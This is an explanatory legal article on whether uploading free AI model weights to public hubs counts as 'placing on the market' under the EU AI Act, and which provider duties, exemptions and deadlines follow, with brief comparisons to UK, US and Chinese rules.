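# How "placing on the market" applies to freely downloadable AI model weights in the EU, the UK, the US and China

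## What are downloadable weights, and what does "placing on the market" mean?

"Placing on the market" is a term of European Union product law. It means the first supply of a product in the EU for distribution or use, which is when the product must meet EU rules. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends the term to AI models. Developers release many of these models as free downloads by putting the files on a public website, where anyone can copy them. The term comes from rules for machines, toys and other goods made in countable units, and people who apply those rules to software disagree about how it fits. The United Kingdom, the United States and China use other legal concepts for such uploads, namely supply, export and service to the public.

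### Weights, code and remote access

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function containing billions of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights until the function's outputs fit the training data well. The developer then saves the weights as ordinary files. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes.

A programmer writes source code, and another programmer can read it, find the line responsible for some behaviour and change it. But nobody writes weights by hand, and nobody can work out in full what a model will do by reading them. To run the model, a separate program has to load the weights on a computer with enough memory. That program is often short and generic, so the same software can run hundreds of different models. A typical release therefore contains the weights, a configuration file that describes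 the model's structure, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and some documentation.

Most people never handle these files, because they use models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor traffic, block abusive customers, and replace the model or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can also train it further (fine-tuning) to weaken or remove the refusals the developer built in.

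### What happens in a release

A release usually starts on a model hub such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. The developer creates a repository there, which is a folder with a version history and may be private at first, and uploads the files. The developer then adds a licence and a model card, which describes the model and its intended uses, and makes the repository public. From then on anyone can download the files with a click or a one-line command, although some developers require users to log in and accept the licence first.

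The hub's servers deliver the files, so the developer sends nothing to anyone in particular and may see little more than a download count. Users then upload copies to other hubs, share them directly with each other, compress them by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation), or fine-tune them and upload the result under a new name. If the developer later deletes the original page, those copies remain.

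The licence determines what downloaders may lawfully do and whether an open-weight model is also open-source. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in 2023 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, commercially or not, as long as they keep the licence text and notices. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 under its own licence. Most people can download, alter and share those weights for free too, but they must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. Both models are open-weight, but only Mistral 7B has a free and open-source licence in the sense that matters here. The difference affects a developer's obligations because the European Commission, in its questions and answers on the AI Act, reserves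 certain exemptions for models whose licence allows access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation.

### The definitions in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. Under Article 3(10), "making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under Article 3(9), "placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. Under Article 3(3), the "provider" of a model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Free weights can therefore be placed on the market, but only if they are supplied as part of a commercial activity and for the EU market.

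Much depends on whether a model has been placed on the market, because the Act has fewer concepts for models than for systems. An AI system is a working application, and a model is the component inside it. For systems, the Act has a second trigger called "putting into service", which covers supply for first use and a provider's own use. It also defines importers and distributors of systems. None of these definitions extends to a model on its own. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so placing on the market helps determine whether the Act's rules for such models apply.

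These definitions are current as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed only one existing definition in Article 3, "safety component", and added two for categories of smaller company.

### A vocabulary made for goods

The wording is older than the AI Act and belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a common set of rules for marketing products in the EU. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) traces the framework to a decision and a regulation of 2008. The AI Act repeats the framework's definition of "making available" almost word for word, leaving out only "consumption".

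Lawyers consult the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of these terms. The guide is not binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes it as key to interpreting those rules and says it applies mainly to goods with the CE mark, such as machinery, toys, medical equipment and drones.

In the Blue Guide, both terms refer to each individual product, not to a type of product. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 identical kettles. The manufacturer or an importer places each kettle on the market separately, by first supplying it to a distributor or a user, and this can happen only once for each kettle in the whole EU. When a shop later sells that kettle, the shop makes it available but does not place it on the market again. Kettles that are still in the manufacturer's warehouse, and not yet on offer,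 have not been placed on the market. If new safety rules start to apply before they are, those kettles must meet the new rules, even though identical ones are already in people's kitchens.

Placing on the market also requires a transfer, which the European Commission describes as an offer or agreement, written or verbal, between two or more persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. A gift or a loan is enough, and no physical handover is needed.

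### Where a download fits badly

The developer uploads one set of weight files, and each download creates a new copy, so there are no physical units to count. One could say that the model enters the market once, when it is first supplied, or that each copy enters the market separately, when it is created.

The same dispute has already arisen over ordinary software under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products that uses the same terms. OSADL, an association for users of open-source software in industry, records that people read "product" in both ways, and it recommends the strictest reading as the safe one. *Placing software on the market*, an email by Zimmermann (2025), reproduces an argument for counting copies by Tobie Langel, a participant in a working group on open-source compliance. Langel argues that the product is the specific item in a transaction,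 which for software means the download. Manufacturers must keep their documentation for ten years after placing a product on the market. Langel points out that if that date were the same for every copy, a company that sold one program for twelve years could reach the end of the ten years while it was still selling the program.

The Commission has since taken the opposite view for software. Under its July 2026 guidance, a finished version is placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially in the EU, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Later downloads of that version only count as making it available. This seems more workable for a file that anyone can copy at no cost, but the guidance is not binding and concerns a different law.

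For AI, the texts do not settle the point directly. The Digital Omnibus still counts high-risk AI systems in "individual units", although for one transitional period the EU lets the date of the first unit count for all later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not discuss copies in their account of a model's lifecycle. They use "model" in a broad sense, with a lifecycle that starts at the main training run and includes anything the same provider later does to the model. Under the software guidance, by contrast, Orrick reports that variants with different components, configurations or functions are distinct products. A developer that publishes a full-size and a compressed version of its weights could therefore have one model under the AI Act and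 two products under the Cyber Resilience Act, if that act applies to the files at all.

The idea of a transfer between two parties is easier to apply, though some difficulty remains. A public page with a download button looks much like a standing offer, and the Blue Guide covers free transfers. But the developer usually doesn't know who downloads the weights, and often has no contract with them beyond the licence. A licence mainly grants permission under copyright, and in a footnote the European Commission excludes intellectual property rights from the rights whose transfer counts. A lawyer arguing that a download falls within the Blue Guide would do better to rely on possession of the copy than on the licence.

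It is harder to determine when a worldwide download reaches the EU market in particular. Recital 97 of the AI Act lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, but it leaves this question open. For goods sold online, the Blue Guide's test is whether the seller targets users in the EU, and a website that is merely accessible there does not meet it. Relevant signs include where the seller ships, the languages offered and the means of payment, and physical delivery to an EU customer settles the matter. A free download involves no shipping, payment or customs check, and its page is often in English and addressed to the whole world, so most of the usual evidence is missing, whatever the developer intended.

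Commercial activity is also harder to recognise in a free download than in a shop sale. The European Commission understands it as supply in a business-related context and judges it case by case, considering the regularity of the supplies, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can meet the test, while occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities normally do not. A company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services is more likely to meet it than a student who uploads an experiment, and many developers fall between the two.

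Downloadable weights are harder to recall than physical products. The manufacturer of a dangerous kettle can ask for it back, and shops can take it off the shelves. A developer can delete a repository or post a warning, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. The AI Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal", but only for AI systems, and recall there means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

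### Why the label matters

The date a model is placed on the market can change its provider's compliance deadline by up to two years. The European Commission states that providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of later models must comply from the start, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. If a company uploaded its weights in July 2025 and the upload placed the model on the market once, the company has the longer period. If each download places a new item on the market, as each new kettle is placed on the market separately, the company lost the longer period with the first European download on or after 2 August 2025.

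The label also identifies who must act and who enforces. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model owes the duties and only the European Commission can enforce them, while national authorities supervise most other products.

Outside the EU, the triggering event differs. Product law imposes duties when an item enters a market, export law when it is transferred abroad or to a foreigner, and service regulation when someone carries on an ongoing activity. One upload can raise all of these questions at once, before different authorities.

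The main test in British product statutes is whether a product was supplied. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 counts gifts and loans as supply, as well as sales, so a free product can still be supplied. It is less clear whether a file delivered without a disc or other physical carrier counts as a product or "goods".

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover sending controlled software or technology abroad and, in some cases, releasing it to a foreign person within the United States. Emailing such material to a colleague abroad can therefore be an export, even with no market or customer involved. The rules generally do not cover material that its owner has published without restrictions on passing it on.

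China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to those who provide generative AI services to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the lead regulator. A typical provider runs a chatbot. The question for downloadable weights is whether a developer who publishes them but does not run the model for users is providing a service.

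## Does uploading free weights place them on the EU market?

A company that uploads a general-purpose model to a public hub for anyone in the world to download has very probably placed it on the EU market. The European Commission interprets the AI Act this way, and it alone enforces this part of the Act. The answer is less certain for universities, charities and private individuals, and for developers whose licences exclude Europeans. Under the definition, it depends on whether the upload is a supply, is part of a commercial activity, reaches the EU market, and is the first supply there.

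### The upload as a supply

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give the fullest official answer. Paragraph 53 lists nine examples of placing a model on the market, including the model's first upload to a public hub, repository or similar site that offers it on the EU market as a direct download. Other examples include offering the model through an API or a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot or a phone app. The Commission's *General FAQ* is briefer but also lists downloads.

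Paragraph 51 explains who the provider is. If one organisation develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another organisation hosts, the developer is the provider. If a company hires a contractor to build a model and then releases it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. When several institutions have a model built for them and release it together, the provider is usually their coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. Open models often come from such collaborations, so partners would benefit from agreeing before the release who will be the provider.

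The European Commission's Blue Guide supports treating an upload as a supply. It counts as supply any offer that could lead to the actual supply of an existing product, such as an advertising campaign. A public repository with a working download button fits that description even before anyone has downloaded the weights.

The limits on what counts as placing on the market also seem to apply to weights. An offer to supply something not yet manufactured does not count, so a company that announces a model while it is still training has not placed it on the market. Goods in a manufacturer's warehouse are not yet on the market either, and weights in a private repository seem to be in much the same position. Pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing are also excepted. A developer who sends unfinished weights to a few outside testers could rely on this exception, but it would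 be hard to apply it to a public "preview" that anyone may download and build on.

Neither the European Commission's guidelines nor the Blue Guide binds a court. In paragraph 9 of the guidelines, the Commission accepts that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' examples also require case-by-case assessment, a caveat that the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) repeated. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2025 that the Commission had not updated the Blue Guide for several years.

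A developer would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that disagrees with the Commission's reading has to be prepared to go to court.

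The ninth example is the broadest. It treats a model that its developer never hands to anyone as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the Blue Guide, which requires a transfer between two persons and normally excludes products made for one's own use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out arguments on both sides, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. For downloadable weights, the dispute mainly affects the date on which the model is placed on the market. If the Commission is right, that may be well before the company uploads the files.

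### Why the price is irrelevant

The Act's definition covers free supply as well as paid supply. *Weil's Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a law firm's guide of November 2025, explains that the test is met by making the model available to others in the EU, even without selling it. This rule makes sense for ordinary goods because a free toy can injure a child as easily as one from a shop, and if free products were exempt, a manufacturer could escape the rules by giving the product away and earning its money on something else.

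The AI Act exempts the providers of some free and open-source models from part of their duties. This also suggests that a free release can place a model on the market, since otherwise these providers would have few duties to be exempted from. So a developer cannot rely on the zero price alone. It has to argue that it was not engaged in a commercial activity, and a lack of income from the model is one piece of evidence among several.

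### When is an upload a commercial activity?

The Blue Guide's factors for identifying a commercial activity (regularity, the kind of product and the supplier's intentions) are open-ended and unranked. The Commission wrote them for people who sell goods, and they are hard to apply to weights because a single upload can lead to a million downloads, and it is not obvious whether that counts as one occasional supply or a very regular one.

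Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), the best-known guide for open-source developers, leaves the question open. It appeared on 4 August 2025, two days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) presents it as a joint publication with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. All three organisations have an interest in light rules for open releases, but they were cautious on this point. They call the exact limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". They think commercial activity is unlikely to include individual hobbyists, and that it does not automatically include sharing files on a hub under an open-source licence without making money from them.

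Hugging Face takes that last point from the Cyber Resilience Act, which treats free and open-source software as non-commercial if its maker does not monetise it. The company concedes in its guide that this wording is probably not binding for the AI Act. Applying it there would also leave the AI Act's own exemption for open models with little to cover. In the Commission's view, that exemption applies only if the provider does not monetise the model, and hardly any such models would need it if every unmonetised release were non-commercial and so outside the rules altogether. The exemption would still help companies that give a model away and sell optional support alongside it, since the Commission does not treat that as monetising the model. But it would be odd to limit the exemption to such companies when the Act's recitals justify it by what open models contribute to research and innovation.

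### The research exclusion

A developer's model may also fall outside the Act entirely, because Article 2(6) excludes AI models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

The Act's research exclusion requires scientific research to be the sole purpose. Hugging Face suggests that the exclusion applies when a project aims "primarily" at releasing a model as a scientific artefact, particularly in academic and not-for-profit settings. But a primary purpose leaves room for others, and a court would probably start from the narrower word, "sole". The Act also defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what it would mean to put a bare file of weights into service for research. Pistillo's memorandum gives particular attention to the complexity of this exception.

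Two provisions resemble Article 2(6) but apply only until a model is placed on the market. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in its work on internal deployment, excludes research, testing and development carried out before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model contains an exception with the same limit. If a public upload places the model on the market, neither provision applies once the model can be downloaded, and only Article 2(6) might still apply.

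It is also unclear whose purpose counts. A shop could download a university's experimental model and use it to answer customers. Article 2(6) refers to the purpose for which the model was developed, so the shop's use should not by itself cancel the exclusion. But the licence is evidence of that purpose. The Apache licence permits commercial use from the outset, which weakens a claim that the model serves only research.

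A research-only licence fits the claim much better, but the Commission does not accept such a licence as free and open-source. A developer who chooses one and then fails to establish the exclusion must therefore meet the full set of duties.

### Four uploaders

If a company sells access to a model through an API and also uploads the same weights for free, every factor in the Blue Guide suggests that the upload is a commercial activity: the company supplies AI regularly, the free version advertises the paid one, and both are part of its business. Arguing that the upload was a gift to the community would not help the company, because offering the API in the EU places the model on the market anyway. A company has a better case that an upload is non-commercial when its researchers publish a small experimental model with a paper and no product uses the model. The business context remains, but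 the sole purpose may have been research.

A university that trains one model, publishes the weights with a paper and does nothing further with the model is in a much stronger position. It can argue that it did not supply the model in a business-related context, and it can also invoke Article 2(6). A footnote in the guidelines supports its case. When the European Commission set 10^23 FLOP as its rough threshold for a general-purpose model, it removed several smaller models from its reference examples because non-commercial groups, such as academics and research non-profits, had trained them purely for research. The Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. The footnote does not formally exempt universities, and the Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and other bodies. The university's case is weaker if it issues new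 versions on a schedule for business users, or if a company paid it to build the model.

Non-profit organisations are the hardest to classify, and their legal form does not decide the matter. A foundation that releases a new model every few months, with documentation written for companies, is supplying models regularly, even if its intentions are charitable. In a table of who owes which duties, Hugging Face's guide uses OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as the example of an open model whose provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The table is meant to illustrate types of licence, so it may not reflect a considered view on commercial activity. The example is still some evidence that the Act can cover non-profits, because the guide's reading of the rules is elsewhere favourable to open developers.

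In principle, hobbyists who upload models only occasionally do not place them on the EU market. Few people will train a general-purpose model at home anyway, because a graphics card that sustains 10^14 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10^23 FLOP. Most hobbyists fine-tune somebody else's model, and the Commission regards them as providers only if they use very large amounts of compute.

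The protection has limits. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the current Blue Guide dropped an earlier statement that sales between consumers are generally not commercial, which gives authorities more room to pursue private individuals on online platforms. Someone who uploads large models every month and lives on sponsorship would risk having the activity treated as commercial, even if they call it a hobby.

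### Is being downloadable from Europe enough?

The Blue Guide's targeting test comes from Article 6 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers online and other distance sales. An offer meets the test if the seller directs its activities, by any means, to a member state, but not if the offer is merely accessible there.

The Regulation's test is wider than the older one. According to 2024 slides from DG GROW, the Commission's department for industry, the 2016 Blue Guide required the website to target the EU and include an ordering and shipping system. A free download involves no shipping, so it would be unlikely to meet that test. The 2022 edition keeps the old sentence but adds the Regulation's wording, which suits downloads better.

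The Regulation still applies by analogy at most, because it refers to products offered for sale and nobody is selling free weights. Since a download lacks most of the usual signs, an authority would probably learn more from other facts, such as whether the developer advertises good performance in Polish or Greek on the model card, has European customers or an office in the EU, or discusses compliance with the AI Act in its documents.

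The rule that delivery to a user in the EU settles whether a product has been placed on the EU market is expressly about physical delivery, and the Blue Guide also requires that the supplier's product be intended for end use in the EU. A lawyer could try to avoid the targeting test by arguing that a completed download is equivalent to physical delivery, so the first download in Europe would be enough, whatever the developer had intended. But the supplier's purpose matters elsewhere in product law too. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?*, which explains the rules on energy-efficient products, refers to a first supply "with a view to" distribution or use within the EU.

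If a developer offers weights to everybody without mentioning Europe, the Commission would probably conclude that the offer includes the EU, because the guidelines' example of an upload to a hub does not require marketing aimed at Europe. That seems right for a large company with users everywhere. But a small laboratory in Vietnam that writes only in Vietnamese, for Vietnamese users, could fairly argue that it does not intend to offer its weights in the EU, even though its page is accessible there.

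### Weights that reach Europe inside someone else's product

Even the Vietnamese laboratory could become a provider later, without doing anything further, if its model comes to the EU inside another company's product. Paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines cover models that other companies build into their own AI systems, including models first released outside the EU. If a developer makes a model available to such a company on the EU market, the developer has placed the model there and is its provider.

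Suppose a laboratory in Canada publishes weights, and a company in Brazil downloads them, builds a translation app and starts selling it to hotels in Portugal. The European Commission considers the model placed on the EU market on the day the app is, and treats the Canadian laboratory as the model's provider even if it doesn't know about the app. If the laboratory had excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems meant for the EU, the Commission would instead treat the Brazilian company as the provider of both the model and the app.

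The Commission's stated aim that all general-purpose models used in the EU should comply with the Act is sensible, but the legal basis is weak. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and here the developer has done nothing to supply the model in the EU. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when a system containing it goes on sale, but this applies to a provider that builds its own model into its own system. The guidelines extend this treatment to models that others build into their systems.

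They also depart from the usual approach to goods. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that builds a component into a finished product and sells that product in the EU is responsible for all of it. But the Brazilian company may know almost nothing about how the laboratory trained the model, and only the laboratory could document it properly.

The guidelines do not explain how this fits with the requirement of a commercial activity. If a student's model ends up in a commercial app, the app maker is acting commercially but the student is not. The definition requires the supply itself to be part of a commercial activity, so the student should fall outside it, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

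### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer that wants to stay off the EU market can write the exclusion into the licence, but the wording matters. A licence that merely grants no rights to people located in the EU is probably too narrow. It would not stop the Brazilian company from building an app for Portugal, and the guidelines require the exclusion to cover that kind of integration. A licence that barred European developers but allowed European consumers to use finished products containing the model would be even less effective, because the licensor would have agreed in writing to the model's use in the EU.

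A sentence on the model card such as "not intended for the EU" is also doubtful if it contradicts an attached licence that grants worldwide rights, as the Apache licence does. To meet the guidelines' wording, the licence should rule out distribution and use in the EU, and integration into any system destined for the EU.

The file usually stays on the hub, which can still deliver it to a computer in Berlin even if the licence excludes the EU. The guidelines do not mention technical barriers. The developer's best argument is that the definition requires a supply *for* distribution or use on the EU market, which it has refused to make. It can also argue that accessibility alone is not enough in ordinary product law.

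However, the developer knows that Europeans will download the file and could make downloading harder by asking users to state their country before access, or by asking the hub to block European addresses, if the hub offers that. A sceptical official would also consider whether the developer recruits European customers for its API while its licence excludes Europeans from the weights. If so, the exclusion may not protect the developer at all, because the API places the same model on the market.

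The guidelines also have a gap, because the Commission wrote the exclusion into the paragraphs about models released outside the EU but not into the paragraph on models made available to a company in the EU. A German company that ignores the licence and downloads the weights directly from the hub could fall under either. A footnote ties the exclusion to the general definition of making available, so the same reasoning ought to apply to both situations. The German company would then become the provider if it built the model into a product, which seems fair because it broke the licence terms.

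If a person in Berlin downloads the excluded model for private use, the developer has not supplied it for the EU market and the user has not placed it on the market. People in the EU would then be using a general-purpose model that has no provider, which the Commission wanted to avoid. This can happen because the law regulates supply, while anyone can copy the weights.

The Commission expects a free and open-source licence to give access to anyone interested, without unfair discrimination based on, for example, country of origin. A developer that excludes Europeans would therefore struggle to claim the open-source exemptions if the exclusion failed to keep its model off the EU market.

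### Which date counts?

Under the Commission's approach, a model has a single date of placing on the market. The Commission's hub example refers to the model's first upload, and it defines the lifecycle broadly, so a version that the same provider later fine-tunes or compresses is still the same model. A new main training run produces a new model, even if the product name stays the same.

The extra time that Article 111(3) gives to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 supports this reading, because it would make little difference if every download were a new placing. The argument against this reading is that the guidelines refer back to the Blue Guide, which counts each item separately. Under the Blue Guide, when a buyer in the EU orders a finished product directly from a seller abroad, that item is placed on the market when the order goes through. By analogy, each download would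 be a separate placing with its own date. A weaker version of the analogy would date the model's placing from its first download in the EU instead of its upload, a difference of minutes for a popular model but possibly months for an obscure one.

The table shows how the Commission's single-date approach applies to some ordinary sequences of events. Each example involves a general-purpose model, a provider acting commercially, and no earlier internal use that would count as placing the model on the market.

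| What the provider does | Likely date of placing on the EU market |
|---|---|
| Offers the model in the EU through an API in March 2025 and uploads the weights in October 2025 | March 2025 |
| Uploads the weights in June 2025 and a compressed version in November 2025 | June 2025 |
| Uploads the weights to a private repository in July 2025 and opens it to the public in September 2025 | September 2025 |
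| Uploads the weights in May 2025 with an effective exclusion of the EU, and lifts the exclusion in January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Trains a successor from scratch and uploads it under the old name in November 2025 | November 2025 for the successor |

In the first two rows, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before the cut-off. Under the guidelines, this longer period covers the model's whole lifecycle, so it also applies to the October weights and the November compressed version. In the other rows, the duties apply from the start. The provider in the third row would also have until 2027 if the private repository had been open to customers in the EU in July, since the Commission also lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market.

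A developer that was halfway through a training run on 2 August 2025 gets no extra time, because the start of training does not count. The Commission did, however, invite such developers to tell its AI Office about any difficulties they expected. If an outside developer retrains the weights heavily enough to become a provider itself, its version has its own date rather than the original one.

Article 111(3) gives providers of weights released before the cut-off two extra years to comply, but it makes no exception for models that a developer has abandoned or taken down. A company that uploaded a large model in 2023 and deleted the page a year later still placed it on the market. Read literally, the text requires that company to comply by August 2027. This is stricter than product law usually is. Under the Blue Guide, goods that complied with the rules when they entered the market can still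 be sold after the rules change.

The European Commission has relaxed this for training data, where catching up would be hardest. Under paragraph 111, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if that is impossible for past actions, if information about the data is missing, or if recovering it would be disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps. The concession is realistic for open weights, because retraining a model would not change the copies people already have.

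### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus did not change the definitions of placing and making available on the market. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes it in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* as keeping the AI Act's basic approach and mainly adjusting deadlines and supervisors' powers. The first delays listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are for high-risk AI systems.

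The guidelines may change sooner than the Act, because the Commission can amend or withdraw them and has promised to review them in light of experience and court rulings. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version. The AI Office also published questions and answers in 2026 on subjects including open-source and modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. Disputes settled in these discussions do not reach the Court of Justice, so developers may wait a long time for a binding answer on non-profits, research models and licences that exclude the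 EU.

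## What duties follow in the EU, and who owes them?

A developer whose upload places a general-purpose model on the EU market owes up to five main duties under Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act. Three of them do not apply if the release is genuinely free and open-source. If the model has systemic risk, all five apply regardless, and Article 55 adds duties that are hard to carry out for a file anyone can copy. Someone who alters the weights and uploads the result usually owes none of these duties, because the Commission treats them as a new provider only if the retraining is very heavy.

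The July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer these duties, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

### The basic duties

Article 53 requires the provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation for the authorities, which the provider must hand over if the AI Office asks. According to the European Commission's summary, it covers the model's architecture, training and testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The second set goes to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It describes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider must keep both sets up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

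Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, so the policy must include a way to identify and respect those reservations. The summary follows a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 applies only to providers outside the EU. Before placing a model on the market, they must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate, so that the AI Office has a contact there.

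| Duty | Ordinary licence | Free and open-source release | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
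| Notification and Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

The two copyright-related duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's guidelines explains that a free licence does not necessarily show what the developer trained on or how it complied with copyright law. This reasoning is sound, since a photographer cannot tell from the weights whether a developer used her pictures.

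These duties have begun to affect what people do on model hubs. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of repositories on Hugging Face, describes developers discussing their Article 53 obligations and adapting their repositories.

A separate exemption in Article 2(12), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or subject to transparency duties under Article 50. A developer who publishes a chatbot together with its weights therefore has to check two exemptions with different conditions.

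### Which licences qualify?

The exemption for models has three conditions, which the European Commission explains in paragraphs 76 to 92 of the guidelines. The licence must grant four freedoms, the developer must publish the weights with certain information, and the developer must not monetise the model.

To qualify, a licence must grant all four freedoms: access, use, modification and distribution. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying. The developer must not use its intellectual property to restrict or charge for use, although it can require attribution. It may also require people who share altered versions to do so on the same or comparable terms, as "copyleft" software licences do.

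The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that takes effect above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Llama 3.1 fails the test because its licence sets a threshold of 700 million monthly users. Very few companies reach it, but the test concerns the licence's terms, not how many companies they affect. Mistral 7B passes because the Apache licence contains none of the disqualifying terms.

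Safety restrictions are harder to assess because the guidelines are not entirely consistent. Paragraph 80 calls for use without restrictions, except those on attribution and sharing terms. But paragraph 84 allows licensors to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The most sensible reading is that paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80. On that reading, the Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software and accepts no restrictions on fields of use.

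A clause against designing biological weapons would probably qualify as a safety restriction, but one against competing with the licensor would not. Many acceptable use policies are harder to classify because they cover both serious dangers and matters such as spam or the developer's reputation. On a strict reading, a provider could lose the whole exemption over one disproportionate clause. A developer who wants both the exemption and some safety terms should keep those terms short and be ready to explain the risk each one addresses.

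The developer may also verify users before they download the model, if this is a reasonable safety or security measure and does not unfairly discriminate.

### What must the developer publish?

Besides the weights, the developer must publish information on the model's architecture and usage, in a form clear enough for people to use and modify the model. At a minimum, the usage information must cover the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain the technical means needed to build the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

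A good model card and configuration file would cover much of this. But a repository with only a weights file and a one-line description would not qualify, even under the Apache licence.

This condition also reduces the value of the exemption. An exempt provider does not have to prepare formal documentation for downstream developers, but it has to publish much of the same information to qualify. The exemption mainly saves it the work of documenting its training process, test results, computing resources and energy consumption for the authorities and, if it is outside the EU, the cost of a representative.

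### Paid support, advertising and personal data

The Commission takes the condition that an exempt model must not be monetised from recital 103, which rules out the exemption where people must pay for access, use, modification or distribution. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not mention monetisation. A recital helps to interpret a law but is not itself binding, so a provider could challenge the condition in court. The challenge would be weak if the provider charged for the weights, because the licence would hardly be "free", but stronger if the provider's only income came from advertisements on the download page.

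The European Commission looks at whether people can obtain and use the model without paying, directly or indirectly. A company may sell optional support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. The company loses the exemption if users must buy support or maintenance to get access, or if the model does not work without a paid service. Dual licensing, with free academic use and paid commercial use, also counts as monetisation.

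Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to it through an API. The guidelines do not mention this arrangement specifically, but it closely resembles their example of paid services offered alongside a model that remains free, so selling API access should not remove the exemption.

Advertising counts as monetisation when the provider hosts the model exclusively on its own platform and shows paid advertisements to visitors. This example does not cover a provider that also puts the weights on a hub where people can download them without seeing its advertisements.

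The rule on personal data may affect more developers. Under paragraph 87, requiring personal data in exchange for the model has the same effect as charging money, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. For example, a developer that asks for a name, employer and email address before each download can probably keep the exemption if it uses them only to screen out known attackers or people under sanctions, but it loses the exemption if it passes the list to its sales team.

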